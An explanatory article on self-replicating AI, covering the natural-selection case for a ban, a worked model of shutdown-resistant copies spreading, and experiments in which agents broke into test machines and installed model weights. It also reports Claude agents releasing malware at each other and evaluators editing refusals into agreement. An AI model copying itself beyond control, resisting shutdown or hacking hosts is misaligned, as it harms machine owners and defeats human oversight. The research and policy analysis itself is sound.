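# Should self-replicating AI be banned? The argument from natural selection

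## What it means for an AI system to copy itself

In AI safety, self-replication means that an AI system produces a working copy of itself on other hardware without a human carrying out the steps. If the copies can also copy themselves, the process can continue without human help, and the system is called a self-replicating AI system. Some researchers argue that governments should prohibit such systems. They reason that if the copies differ from one another and spread in an open environment, natural selection would favour those that take whatever resources they can reach and are hard to switch off. The dispute is over whether this argument holds and whether it is strong enough to justify a ban.

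Concern about self-replicating AI goes back at least to the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, whose signatories wanted strict controls on systems designed to improve or replicate themselves. It became pressing in 2026, when experiments moved towards ordinary household equipment. On 12 October, Zhou and Freeman wrote in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) that small models may be months away from being able to spread across devices like smart ovens and cheap television boxes. Both work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Critics objected within days. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, replied that the experiments had shown no self-replication at all (The Dispute Index, *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics*, 2026). The disagreement is partly about how well the tests matched the real world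 and partly about what counts as self-replication.

### What there is to copy

A language model is a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, with a fixed procedure for using them to turn input text into output text. Running that procedure is called inference. Anyone with the weights and a big enough computer can run the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet through an interface called an API. Anyone can download the weights of open-weight models, such as those in Alibaba's Qwen series.

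A model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a programmer wraps it in software called scaffolding, or a harness. As *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes, the scaffolding sends the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model writes its chosen action. The scaffolding executes it, for example by running a command or opening a web page, and adds the outcome to the text the model receives at the next step. This loop repeats until the task ends.

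A working copy of an agent therefore needs the harness, the instructions and saved files that make it this agent rather than another, a machine to run on, and either the weights or access to someone else's copy of them. These parts differ greatly in size. The instructions and saved files may come to about 50 kilobytes, while the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes for each number, fill a terabyte. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits a second, the text files would take a twenty-fifth of a second to send and the weights about nine days. The weights of a model with nine billion parameters would take four hours. Large transfers are also easier to notice. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly points to the noise that sending 100 gigabytes to every newly reached machine would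 make on a company network.

### Four things that go by one name

The most common case is an operator starting more instances of a model because there is more work to do. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering inside Anthropic in August 2026. The company pays for the computing and can stop any of them. The instances multiply but do not self-replicate, because none of them plays a part in starting the next one.

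Agents can also start helpers. One of the agents that Kinniment and colleagues built could hand part of its task to a new subagent, which began with a fresh context and exchanged messages with the agent that started it. A helper is typically the same model with different instructions, so it is a copy only in a loose sense. The operator pays for all the agents through one account and can stop them all by closing it. If the scaffolding lets helpers start their own helpers, their number may grow faster than the operator expected, but only up to the account's limits.

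A personality self-replicator is an agent that spreads by copying the text files that define it, while relying on a model that someone else runs. The idea gained attention with OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that became popular very quickly from late January 2026. The main reason to expect this kind of replicator early is that copying these files is much easier than copying a leading model's weights, which are huge and which some developers guard against theft. An OpenClaw agent doesn't need to copy the weights. Its own files are tiny, the framework is free to download, and any machine with a paid account can call the model. Current agents already have the technical skills to copy themselves this way. In a harmless case, an owner asks her agent to set up a second one on a rented server. Problems would begin if nobody was monitoring the second agent and it made a third.

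At first, the owner pays for that server and for every call to the model. An agent that no longer has an owner would need free hosting, earnings or theft. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes an "API-based replicator" that pays for commercial AI services with stolen credentials. Hosting companies, model providers and payment firms can each cut off the copies they recognise, but recognising them may be harder, since a small program that makes calls to a language model looks much like any other web application. A model provider also can't stop an agent that is able to switch to another model. In *Into the mist*, a newsletter issue about a social network for such agents, Clark (2026) asked what would happen to people's ability to control them when open-weight models are good enough to support them.

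The argument is plausible but has weaknesses. Many of the schemes by which agents try to earn money fail, and a copy that cannot pay its bills stops running. When the idea began to circulate, there were few good measurements of how reliably OpenClaw agents carry out long tasks, and observers often could not tell which of the agents' public posts humans had written or prompted. The people who raised the concern also thought the likely harm (fraud, spam, wasted computing) was closer to that of computer viruses than to a catastrophe. They argued that this replicator deserves attention because it could appear sooner than one that has to move a model, which requires more capability.

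A weight-based replicator moves the model itself. It carries its own weights, or downloads them again from a public site, and runs inference on the machines it reaches. Zhou and Freeman compare the weights to part of a malware payload. The owners of those machines lose computing capacity and pay for the electricity, probably without knowing it. No provider can withdraw the model and no central server can be shut down, so each owner has to deal with their own machine. The copies can also copy themselves, which Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, reports demonstrating in a laboratory. Its agents, running on Qwen models, installed the weights, harness and prompt on another computer in a test network, and a successful copy could then repeat the process on a new target. The researchers had planted the weaknesses that made this possible, and O'Reilly knew of nobody who had done the same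 with a locally run language model outside a laboratory.

Real cases may mix these types. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes Anthropic researchers who are unsure what form replication would take. They mention that a model could spread slowly over badly secured devices, spread quickly through data centres, or scam people for computing credits.

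### Copying, improving, stealing and worms

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing successors meant to be more capable than they are, whereas a copy has the same abilities as its original. Public debate often discusses the two together. Mail & Guardian's *Should humans control autonomous AI?* (2026) is mainly about self-improvement, but its list of remedies includes limits on autonomous replication. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* has "self-improve and spread" in its headline, although the experiments it covers tested setting up and copying models, and no model made a better one. In *We must pressure AI companies*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, Brakel (2026) called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement. A company could comply fully with such limits and still release a model able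 to copy itself. Conversely, a developer can use AI to build better models without any of them ever leaving its servers.

Theft of a model's weights is also different from self-replication. If people break into a developer's servers and copy a model, humans have done the copying, and the stolen model may be unable to copy itself any further. A replicator built on an open-weight model doesn't need stolen weights, because they are already public. Theft can lead to self-replication when thieves or leakers put a capable closed model where it, or the people holding it, can start a chain of copies.

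An ordinary worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human action, and worms have existed for decades. They usually rely on weaknesses their author already knew about. People hope or fear that the model in an AI worm could work out how to run on machines the worm's author had never seen. AI can also be involved in a worm without copying itself. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports an Anthropic experiment in which three instances of a Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, had conflicting objectives for a shared piece of software. The agents released malware against one another that copied itself but did not copy Claude.

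A programmer could also put a small model inside a conventional worm without giving it any role in the worm's spread. The result would technically be an AI system that replicates, so replication alone is a poor measure of danger. It matters much more whether the model gets the program past obstacles that would stop a fixed set of instructions.

### Autonomous replication and adaptation

The wider concept of autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA, comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and was formerly called ARC Evals. Kinniment and colleagues, writing for METR, count a system as capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following without help:

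- make money, whether by freelance work or by crime
- turn money or other resources into more computing power
- install its own weights and scaffolding on new systems, and improve itself
- notice that a strategy is failing and adopt another

Escaping from the developer is deliberately missing from the list. METR wanted a threshold that would still be informative if someone had already leaked or stolen the weights, because in that situation the question is what the system could do next. The reason for having a threshold at all is that beyond it, risk becomes much harder to bound. An evaluator can say something about what one agent might do in an afternoon. It is far more difficult to say what thousands or millions of copies might do over several years, if they can spend their earnings on more copies or on training better successors. (The agents METR tested in 2023 could complete only the easiest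 of its twelve tasks.)

Later authors have used the idea more loosely. Zhou and Freeman describe ARA as a model deploying and propagating itself without human control, and do not mention earning money. In RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Black, Stickland and colleagues divide autonomous replication into obtaining resources, getting model weights out, replicating onto computing hardware, and persisting there. The second of these is the escape that METR left out. AISI cautions that even success on every component would not guarantee that a system could complete the whole process. One RepliBench task, "Recursive Replication", comes closest to the kind of replication the selection argument depends on, because it tests whether the copy can carry out the same copying task.

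### Hard cases

Cloud services often start extra instances of a program automatically when traffic rises and remove them when it falls. The operator's scaling software does this under a rule that a person set, so an AI system scaled this way is not copying itself. A definition that required only that no human carry out the steps at that moment would wrongly count every busy chatbot as self-replicating AI. The case is harder if an agent runs the cluster and decides for itself when to add instances of its own model. If those instances start on other machines, that is self-replication by the definition above, though it happens inside an account whose owner can end it. A ban that ignored the owner's control would prohibit a good deal of routine engineering.

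Some models install a different model instead of copying themselves. In Anthropic's network test, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, did the copying. According to Tom's Hardware, it ran on a separate server because the target machines were too small for it, and it installed Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, on each of them. Kurtzer is right, by the definition used here, that GLM-5.2 did not replicate itself. Switching off its server would have ended the spread. Palisade's closed models also installed Qwen's weights instead of their own. But the same study showed that models in the Qwen family could continue the chain, so a different model could start a lineage of Qwen copies. If the installed system can install another like itself, it is a self-replicating system, regardless of which model installed the first copy.

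An AI system that copies itself because a person told it to still meets the definition, which depends on who carries out the steps. Researchers at Fudan University told two open-weight models to clone themselves, and BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* treats this as the big caveat, since the models were only following orders. The caveat is fair if the question is whether models are inclined to copy themselves, rather than whether they can. METR's evaluators made the same distinction. When a model refused a task, they edited the refusal into agreement and let the run continue, because they were testing ability. A human request for the first copy would also make little difference to a population of copies. The Fudan tests have a different problem under this definition, because the copies were made on the same computer as the original and never had to run on other hardware.

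The remaining case, a copy that needs a paid service run by someone else, still seems to count as a copy. People call a phone app copied when it works on a second phone, even if it is useless without the company's servers. A personality self-replicator copies only its instructions and leaves the part that does the reasoning where it was, but the new agent runs, pursues the same instructions and may be able to make another. Read strictly, METR's list would not count this as ARA, since no weights are installed. Weight-based replicators also depend on other people, for hardware, power and a network connection, but more people would have to act to stop them. Stopping a personality self-replicator would take action by a few companies, rather than by the owner of every machine the replicator has reached.

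## The argument from natural selection

Someone who finds one unwanted copy of an AI system can delete it. The case for banning self-replication is mostly about what a population of copies would become after many rounds of copying and deletion. It relies on the theory of natural selection, which biologists developed to explain how populations change when some variants leave more copies than others.

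### The conditions for natural selection

According to Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory is the geneticist Richard Lewontin's. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's scheme to three conditions:

- variation: the individuals in a population differ in their form, workings or behaviour
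- differences in fitness: some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others
- heredity: offspring resemble their parents in the traits that affect those rates

While all three hold, the population changes. If one variant leaves more offspring than another, and the offspring take after their parents, the next generation contains a larger share of that variant. This is all it means to say that selection "favours" a trait. The reasoning doesn't depend on genes or cells, and Lewontin pointed out that it works whether parents pass on their traits through chromosomes or through culture. It doesn't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria in a flask with more food than they can use will still change in proportion if one divides faster.

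Lewontin's most relevant example involves molecules that are not alive. Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it and added an RNA molecule as a template. The enzyme sometimes made mistakes, which produced variants, including one resistant to a chemical that slows copying. When the chemical was present, ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the resistant variant every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, one resistant molecule among 10,000 would need about 52 minutes to become as common as the ordinary kind. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so neither had an advantage.

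Theorists still disagree about whether natural selection requires reproduction. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population can evolve without reproduction if some members outlast others because of how they interact with their surroundings. This matters a little for AI because it suggests that preventing copying would not entirely remove selection.

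### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied the theory to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), a paper that much of the later debate responds to. He argues that competition leads companies and armed forces to adopt the AI agents that work best, and to let them make more decisions with less checking, because rivals who check less get ahead. The agents differ because users adapt them to different jobs and set them different rules. Developers make new agents by copying, modifying or imitating earlier ones, and some designs spread further than others. All of Lewontin's conditions therefore hold, and Hendrycks concludes that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, whatever the designers intend.

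Hendrycks next argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. The agent doesn't need to have selfish intentions. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, and the habit persists because lions that have it leave more cubs, not because any lion is trying to spread its genes. Hendrycks imagines one company telling its agent never to break the law and another telling its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options and more, so it will generally do better, and other companies will copy it.

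He similarly argues that a company is more likely to deactivate a system that is simple to switch off than one embedded in its daily operations, so the embedded system remains to spread. In a shorter essay for *Time*, *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023), he wrote that "we will select against AIs that are easy to turn off".

Hendrycks concludes from these steps that the most influential future AI systems will tend to be selfish. A careful developer can't prevent this by building an altruistic system, because less careful developers will build systems that outcompete it. His lecture slides, also titled *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, present the danger as a matter of degree, with the strength of selection depending on how much competition and variation there is.

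Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet weakly. Even web browsers, an example Hendrycks uses, meet them. It is much harder to show that natural selection would outweigh everything else that shapes AI systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) identifies training as the most salient selection pressure on today's leading systems. In training, an algorithm adjusts the weights towards a target that the developers have set. According to the report, replacement in the market could become more relevant later. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich doubt that selection of this kind would produce selfish systems.

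Hendrycks's definition of selfishness is also very broad. He says that an AI system often behaves selfishly when it automates a task and leaves someone without a job, a standard that would also cover a combine harvester. Evidence that competition favours selfish systems in this sense would not be enough to show that it favours dangerous ones.

The paper also falls short as an argument for banning self-replication because people do the copying in most of the process it describes. Hendrycks mentions systems' ability to copy themselves onto other computers, but only as one of several harmful features that might give a system an advantage. If governments banned self-replication completely, companies could still buy, copy and imitate whichever agents made them the most money. To support a ban, the argument would have to describe a process in which systems copy themselves.

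### The version about self-replication

*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, an online post, gives a short form of that account. It calls for a nonproliferation treaty before powerful AI systems can replicate and adapt, and argues that acting later would be too late, citing Hendrycks's title as the reason. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels developed the idea at greater length in a 2026 paper on evolvable AI, meaning AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. The abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" settings, where humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" settings, where selection arises in an open environment. The three researchers fear the ecosystem settings. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they recommend above all that AI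 reproduction stay under absolute and complete centralised human control.

The argument can be set out in six steps:

1. AI systems can copy themselves without human help.
2. The copies vary, and they pass their differences on to the copies they make.
3. Conditions in the environment, rather than human choices, determine which copies persist.
4. The copies that persist are opportunistic, meaning that they take resources or openings wherever these appear, and they resist shutdown.
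5. The result is hard to reverse.
6. Governments should therefore prohibit self-replication.

The second and third premises contain Lewontin's conditions, but the third goes further than he did. A dairy herd meets his conditions even though a farmer decides which cows to breed. The first premise matters because it removes the need for someone in the farmer's role. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* says that computers cannot evolve into humans' successors unless they learn to replicate without human intervention and keep getting better at it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, say that current systems have achieved self-replication. They accept that evolution did not produce this ability, but think the ability makes the move to an ecosystem setting possible.

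The fourth premise combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. A copy might be very hard to remove but use so little computing power that it barely affects its host. Another might seize every resource it could reach and so attract attention that gets it quickly shut down. The fifth premise is a further claim, because a resistant population might be slow and expensive to remove but not impossible.

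The conclusion depends on all of the first five premises, so small doubts about each add up. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. That may be more than enough to justify action if the outcome is bad enough, but it is far too low to predict that the outcome will happen.

The sixth step is about what governments should do, which doesn't follow from the first five steps alone because they are only claims about what does or would happen. To reach a prohibition, the argument also needs a premise about policy. One candidate is that governments should prohibit an activity if it could cause serious, hard-to-reverse harm that no milder measure would prevent.

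Müller and colleagues fill the gap with the precautionary principle. They quote the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This supports acting early, but not necessarily a ban, which may not be cost-effective. They then go well beyond the declaration, arguing that when the possibilities include the collapse of human society, the only acceptable course is to base the response on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Many people who accept the declaration's principle would reject this one, since one can find an expert who predicts disaster from almost any powerful technology.

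Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept much of the biology but call the policy consequence underspecified. They want regulators to have a reproducible way to determine when an AI deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, thinks that current techniques are not bringing the world to the verge of uncontrolled AI evolution, and that such evolution would not end the world if it began. He still agrees that self-replicating agents in the wild should probably be banned outright.

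### A worked example

A small calculation shows how resistance to shutdown could spread. Suppose 10,000 copies of a self-replicating AI system are running on other people's machines, and one of them has a heritable difference that makes it harder to shut down. Every five days, each copy makes one more copy. The people trying to stop the system then remove 50% of the ordinary copies and 20% of the resistant ones.

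On average, an ordinary copy leaves 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 copies per generation, and a resistant copy leaves 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. So the ordinary population stays the same size while the resistant one grows by 60% every five days.

| Day | Generation | Ordinary copies | Resistant copies | Resistant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9,999 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 25 | 5 | 9,999 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 10 | 9,999 | 110 | 1.1% |
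| 75 | 15 | 9,999 | 1,153 | 10% |
| 100 | 20 | 9,999 | 12,089 | 55% |
| 125 | 25 | 9,999 | 126,765 | 93% |

The two types become equally common when 1.6ⁿ = 9,999, where n is the number of generations. That gives n = log(9,999) / log(1.6), or about 19.6, so the resistant copies catch up after about 20 generations, or 100 days. Someone who tracked only the total number of copies would have little warning, because after 50 days it would have risen by about 1% and the shutdown effort would still seem to be keeping the population stable.

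The resistant copy in this example needs no goals, not even survival, and no knowledge that anyone is trying to remove it. It may just use less electricity, so that the owners of its host machines take longer to notice it. The resistant RNA likewise had no aim of avoiding the chemical. The table would be the same if the copy resisted shutdown deliberately and had the same removal rate, so evidence about whether language models have a drive for self-preservation cannot settle the selection argument by itself.

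The result depends on both variation and inheritance. If all copies are identical, they have the same growth factor, and there is no rarer, tougher type to take over. Identical copies might still multiply and do damage, as an ordinary computer worm can, but selection would not make them harder to shut down. Without inheritance, selection would not have this effect either. If the one copy escaped removal through luck, its descendants would be as easy to remove as all the others.

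The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the formal basis for Lewontin's conditions, puts both points in one line:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is a trait, w is fitness (the number of copies an individual leaves), and a bar marks an average over the population. The left-hand side is the change in the average trait over one generation. The first term on the right measures how strongly the trait is associated with fitness, and the second measures how much offspring differ from their parents. In the example, z is 1 for a resistant copy and 0 for an ordinary one, so the average is the resistant share. With perfect copying, the second term is zero. When half of the copies are resistant, the first term is 0.15 / 1.3, so the share rises by about 12 percentage points in one generation. If the copies are all identical, the first term is zero and nothing changes. If resistance is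 due to luck, the second term cancels the gain.

The shutdown effort matters as much as the variation, because it gives the resistant type its advantage. Without shutdowns, both types would double every generation and the resistant share would stay at one in 10,000, just as the two kinds of RNA grew equally fast without the chemical. Müller and colleagues make the same comparison with antibiotics in a passage that Boudry quotes, saying that incomplete control selects for the ability to get around it. Defenders could still shrink the whole population, perhaps to nothing, if they removed well over half of each type.

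Copying turns this from a minor effect into a growing problem. If the 10,000 copies could not reproduce and the same removals continued, the resistant copies' share would still grow on average. But both types would decline in number, and all the copies would probably be gone after about three months.

The table shows averages, and chance could change the outcome. People might happen to shut down the first resistant copy before it had many descendants. If each copy's fate is independent of the others', the whole resistant line has a one in 16 chance of dying out. That is a strong assumption for software. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) points out that AI instances of one lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can affect them all at once.

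### Cowen's demand for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen thought that Hendrycks should have done modelling of this kind. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, he complained that the paper consisted of verbal arguments, although evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models. He could not see how the paper supported a probability of doom above 80%, which he attributed to Hendrycks.

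Cowen wanted any model to include two assumptions. The first was that people, at least in the early days, will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them. He doubted that many people want ruthless assistants, and said he didn't look for ruthlessness when he hired. The second was that people can set terms for AI systems much as employers do for workers, by rewarding results and no longer investing in systems that shirk altogether. Both assumptions would make human choices part of the selection process, and Cowen found little about either in the paper.

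These are good objections to Hendrycks's argument, in which customers and companies decide what spreads, but they are weaker against the version about self-replication. If a system copies itself onto a television box without the owner's knowledge, the owner has not chosen it and has no contract with it. Human preferences would still affect which systems existed in the first place, and so what the first copies were like.

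The worked example meets part of Cowen's demand. Its assumptions are explicit, anyone can change the numbers, and it shows that resistance can spread without intention. But it includes neither of his two assumptions. The people in it only remove copies at fixed rates, and they never improve their methods or notice that one type is harder to remove. It also covers only the shutdown half of the fourth premise, since nothing in it makes the resistant copies opportunistic.

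Researchers have since started to build fuller models. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), by its own description a first attempt, adapts the mathematics of biological evolution to AI systems that design their successors. It takes into account that humans will at first decide which systems receive computing power, and therefore which lineages grow. This is close to Cowen's first assumption, though the paper is about recursive self-improvement rather than copying. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* is closer to what Cowen asked for. In its model, human responses affect how AI systems reproduce, and the AI systems' behaviour affects how the human population grows.

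The numbers in the worked example are invented, and the result depends far more on the size of the resistant type's advantage than on its starting share. If the resistant type began as one copy in a million instead of one in 10,000, it would take about 29 generations to catch up instead of 20. If the shutdown effort removed 45% of the resistant copies instead of 20%, catching up would take about 97 generations, or roughly 16 months at five days each, which would give defenders far longer to notice the difference and respond.

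## Whether AI systems can already copy themselves without help

The worked example began with 10,000 copies already running on other people's machines. The argument's first premise is that AI systems can get onto such machines and copy themselves without human help. By mid-October 2026, some models had done this on test networks of well-equipped servers, installing working copies of themselves that could go on to make more. The evidence did not yet show that they could do it on cheap household devices, the subject of the latest warnings. In most of the tests, the researchers also made it much easier than normal to take control of someone else's machine.

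### The "red line" papers

Statements on AI safety often name self-replication as a red line, meaning an ability that developers should never let an AI system acquire. In December 2024, four computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models had already crossed it (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). They built agents on Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion. They told each agent to replicate itself as a running instance on the same computer, then gave it no further directions and did not step in. A trial succeeded if it ended with a second agent that had the same functions, ran separately from the first and stayed running.

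The Qwen agent managed this in nine of ten trials and the Llama agent in five, and neither ever refused. With so few trials these rates are rough. Five successes in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 19% and 81%. Some failures were basic. In three trials the Llama agent never worked out what copying itself involved, for example because it didn't recognise that the copy would need a running model. Another trial failed when an agent shut down its own model, mistaking it for a program that was getting in the way.

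Critics thought the set-up too easy to justify the title. Each agent started in a folder that held its own code and weights. The computer had eight data-centre GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models, and could hold two full copies at once. So the agent didn't have to get into another machine, find one powerful enough or avoid anyone's attention. It only had to complete a programming task, and anyone who found the copy could easily have stopped it. The paper does mention earlier runs in which a compressed version of the system copied itself from one computer to another on a local network. The researchers then moved to a single isolated machine for safety, and the 50% and 90% success rates come from those later runs.

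They also tested a chain of copies by telling an agent to copy itself and then instruct the copy to copy itself. This worked at least once with each model. But the second agent was not told to pass the instruction on, so the chain was due to end with the third agent. A population keeps growing only if each copy inherits the instruction to copy.

In March 2025, the group published a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). They tested 32 systems ten times each and reported that 11 could replicate. This time an agent had to move its code and weights to a separate target, install whatever was missing and start both the model and the agent program there. The targets were software containers on one physical server, and the study's definition of self-replication covers only devices the system can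 already access.

The threshold for counting a system among the 11 was low. The smallest successful model, with 14 billion parameters, succeeded in only 10% of trials, while a model with 123 billion parameters succeeded in 70%. Every successful model scored above 39 on LiveBench, a public benchmark of general ability, and success correlated most strongly with reasoning, language skills and following instructions. The developers probably did not intend to teach these models to replicate, and the ability seems to have come with general competence.

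OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested stronger models and concluded that those models could do only a few of the necessary subtasks. Pan and colleagues complained that the companies had not published enough about their scaffolding for others to reproduce the results. Pan's team used scaffolding that made the model plan three steps ahead and state what was still missing, which may explain part of the disagreement. The tasks may also have differed in difficulty, since an agent that has to earn money or rent a server must do more than one that already has access to its target.

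### Testing the parts separately

RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers much of what the Fudan studies left out. AISI divided autonomous replication into 86 tasks in 20 families and tested five leading models on them. The models could rent cloud machines and get weights out of systems with simple protections. They had more trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. In spring 2025, AISI concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication, although they succeeded at many components and were improving quickly.

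Within a few weeks of each other, the Fudan group announced that 11 systems could replicate themselves, and AISI found no credible threat from models that were mostly stronger. They could both be right, because the Fudan group tested the whole process under easy conditions, while AISI tested parts of it under a wider range of conditions, including difficult ones.

The institute later reported that success on component tasks had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years, but the success rate for a complete replication could be much lower. If a process had four stages, each worked 60% of the time and the failures were independent, the whole process would work about 13% of the time. An agent would do better if it could retry failed stages and worse if its mistakes alerted the machine's owner, which is one reason to test the whole process.

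### From one computer to the next

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Palisade Research, May 2026) describes a test in which AI agents were told to find one of four kinds of planted weakness in another computer, use it to take control, and install a working model there. The results and what the models copied both differed greatly between models.

| Model doing the copying | Weights it installed | Success rate |
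|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | its own | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | its own | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 33% |

The rise from 6% to 81% took less than a year. It is the most quoted result and the easiest to misread, because neither Claude model copied itself. The 81% measures how well Claude can break into a prepared machine and set up someone else's model there.

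The Qwen rows matter more for the first premise because those models did copy themselves. The smaller, newer model did better than the larger one and ran on a single A100, a data-centre GPU. It matched GPT-5.4 and did far better than the previous year's leading closed models. Its copies could then attack new targets, so this was full self-replication within the test network.

At a success rate of 33%, a copy needs about three attempts on average to make one new copy, so the population grows if each copy gets more than three before someone removes it. At 6%, it would need about 17. Every target in Palisade's network had a weakness to find. If only one machine in ten had one, the better Qwen model would need about 30 attempts instead of three. It could still spread, as ordinary worms do despite failing on most of the machines they try. But a language model takes far longer over each attempt,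 and a failed attempt may attract attention.

Security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, who doubted that large weights could cross a company network unnoticed, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". According to Futurism, he told The Guardian that the outcome might look far less scary in a real company with even a medium level of monitoring. Another expert, in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, thought that the most powerful models currently need too much computing to replicate. That is a good reason to doubt that a leading closed model will soon spread from server to server, but it applies less to a model with 27 billion parameters, which takes up about 54 gigabytes.

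### A worm that runs on the machines it infects

In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and the University of Cambridge described a worm that contains a language model. They tested it on an isolated network of servers, workstations and small connected devices. The model fits on a single GPU. According to an overview by the CleverHans research group, infected machines too weak to run the model sent their queries to infected machines that had a GPU.

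With this arrangement, new hosts don't all have to be powerful enough to run the model. A weak machine can carry the worm's instructions while a stronger one does the reasoning. The worm resembles a personality self-replicator in that respect, but no outside company can cut it off, because the model runs on machines the worm has taken over. However, if defenders cleaned up the few infected machines that had GPUs, the others would have no model to reason for them.

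Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, put the success rate for a full attack at roughly 37%. Clark thought this rate was concerning, but low enough for the test to be useful for judging future open-weight models. It is close to Palisade's 33%, but the two are not directly comparable because the networks and targets differed.

*Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz, says that this worm, unlike an ordinary one, worked out its approach as it went. It also says the researchers withheld some operational details to prevent misuse. That is reasonable, but it makes it harder for outsiders to judge how much of the worm's success came from the model and how much from the software around it.

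### Anthropic's test on cheap devices

Palisade's agents and the Toronto worm both needed at least some machines with a data-centre or workstation GPU. Zhou and Freeman, whose October study prompted much of the current debate, asked whether a replicator could spread without such machines. They divided replication into five stages, from finding a target to starting again from the new machine, and ran separate experiments on parts of the process.

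One experiment tested whether Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with nine billion parameters, could get itself running on unfamiliar hardware. The model succeeded on eight of nine types. Tom's Hardware reports that these ranged from small hobbyist boards and Apple computers to data-centre chips from Google and AMD.

The researchers also let the model leave notes for its successors. Centrum.cz reports that the success rate for setting up inference rose from 45% without the notes to between 61% and 84% with them. The weights stayed the same, so later copies were no more intelligent than earlier ones, but they had notes on what had gone wrong before. A replicator could therefore become more reliable as it spread, even if nobody retrained the model. A test of a single attempt by a fresh copy may also underestimate what a long line of copies could do.

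For another experiment, the team bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes at about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B, which has 26 billion parameters, so the researchers put two of its layers on each box. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports a combined speed of 0.39 tokens per second, a token being a word or part of one. At that rate, producing 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes, and an agent may need many thousands to set up a new copy. According to Centrum.cz, setting up inference alone takes 28 to 51 hours for the smaller model and 71 to 150 hours for the larger.

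The third experiment was the only one that covered the full process. GLM-5.2, the large open-weight model that installed Llama 3.1 8B instead of itself, moved through a network of eight emulated Android devices, reaching all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. The results were consistent for this network, but five trials are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the results are compatible with a true rate as low as 30% for reaching all eight. The team had also left every device without authentication, so Anthropic called the result an upper bound on real-world success.

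None of the other open-weight models that Anthropic tested completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing the work. They could ask a larger model for help but, according to Tom's Hardware, could not make meaningful use of that option. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, says that "GLM-5.2 and stronger models" could complete the whole process. GLM-5.2 could still be the only open-weight model to succeed if the stronger models were closed ones, whose weights an agent could not have copied anyway.

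### How much computing a large fleet would have

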